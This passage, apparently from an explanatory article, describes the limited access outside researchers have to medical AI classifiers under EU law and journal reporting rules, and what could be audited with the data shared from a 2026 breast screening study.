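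People outside government get less access. Ajarra and Basu cite Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan. It entitles them to an account of the system's role in the decision, but not to the weights or a test of the network. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers a right of access, but it covers very large online platforms and search engines, not medical classifiers.

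Medical journals mostly ask authors to say what they will share. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for medical prediction models, calls for a statement on the availability of data and code but doesn't require their release. *Radiology*, however, requires authors to disclose code. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* found that two of nine studies had shared their training and test data along with materials such as code.

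Researchers can apply for the images from the 2026 breast screening study in *Nature Cancer*, a process that takes 2 to 12 weeks. Other data are available from the authors on reasonable request. If these include the system's score for each woman, outsiders could obtain the predictions and labels that Haibe-Kains and colleagues asked for in 2020. They could then compare scores across X-ray machines for women with similar breasts and the same outcome, but only the owner could run the system on altered images.
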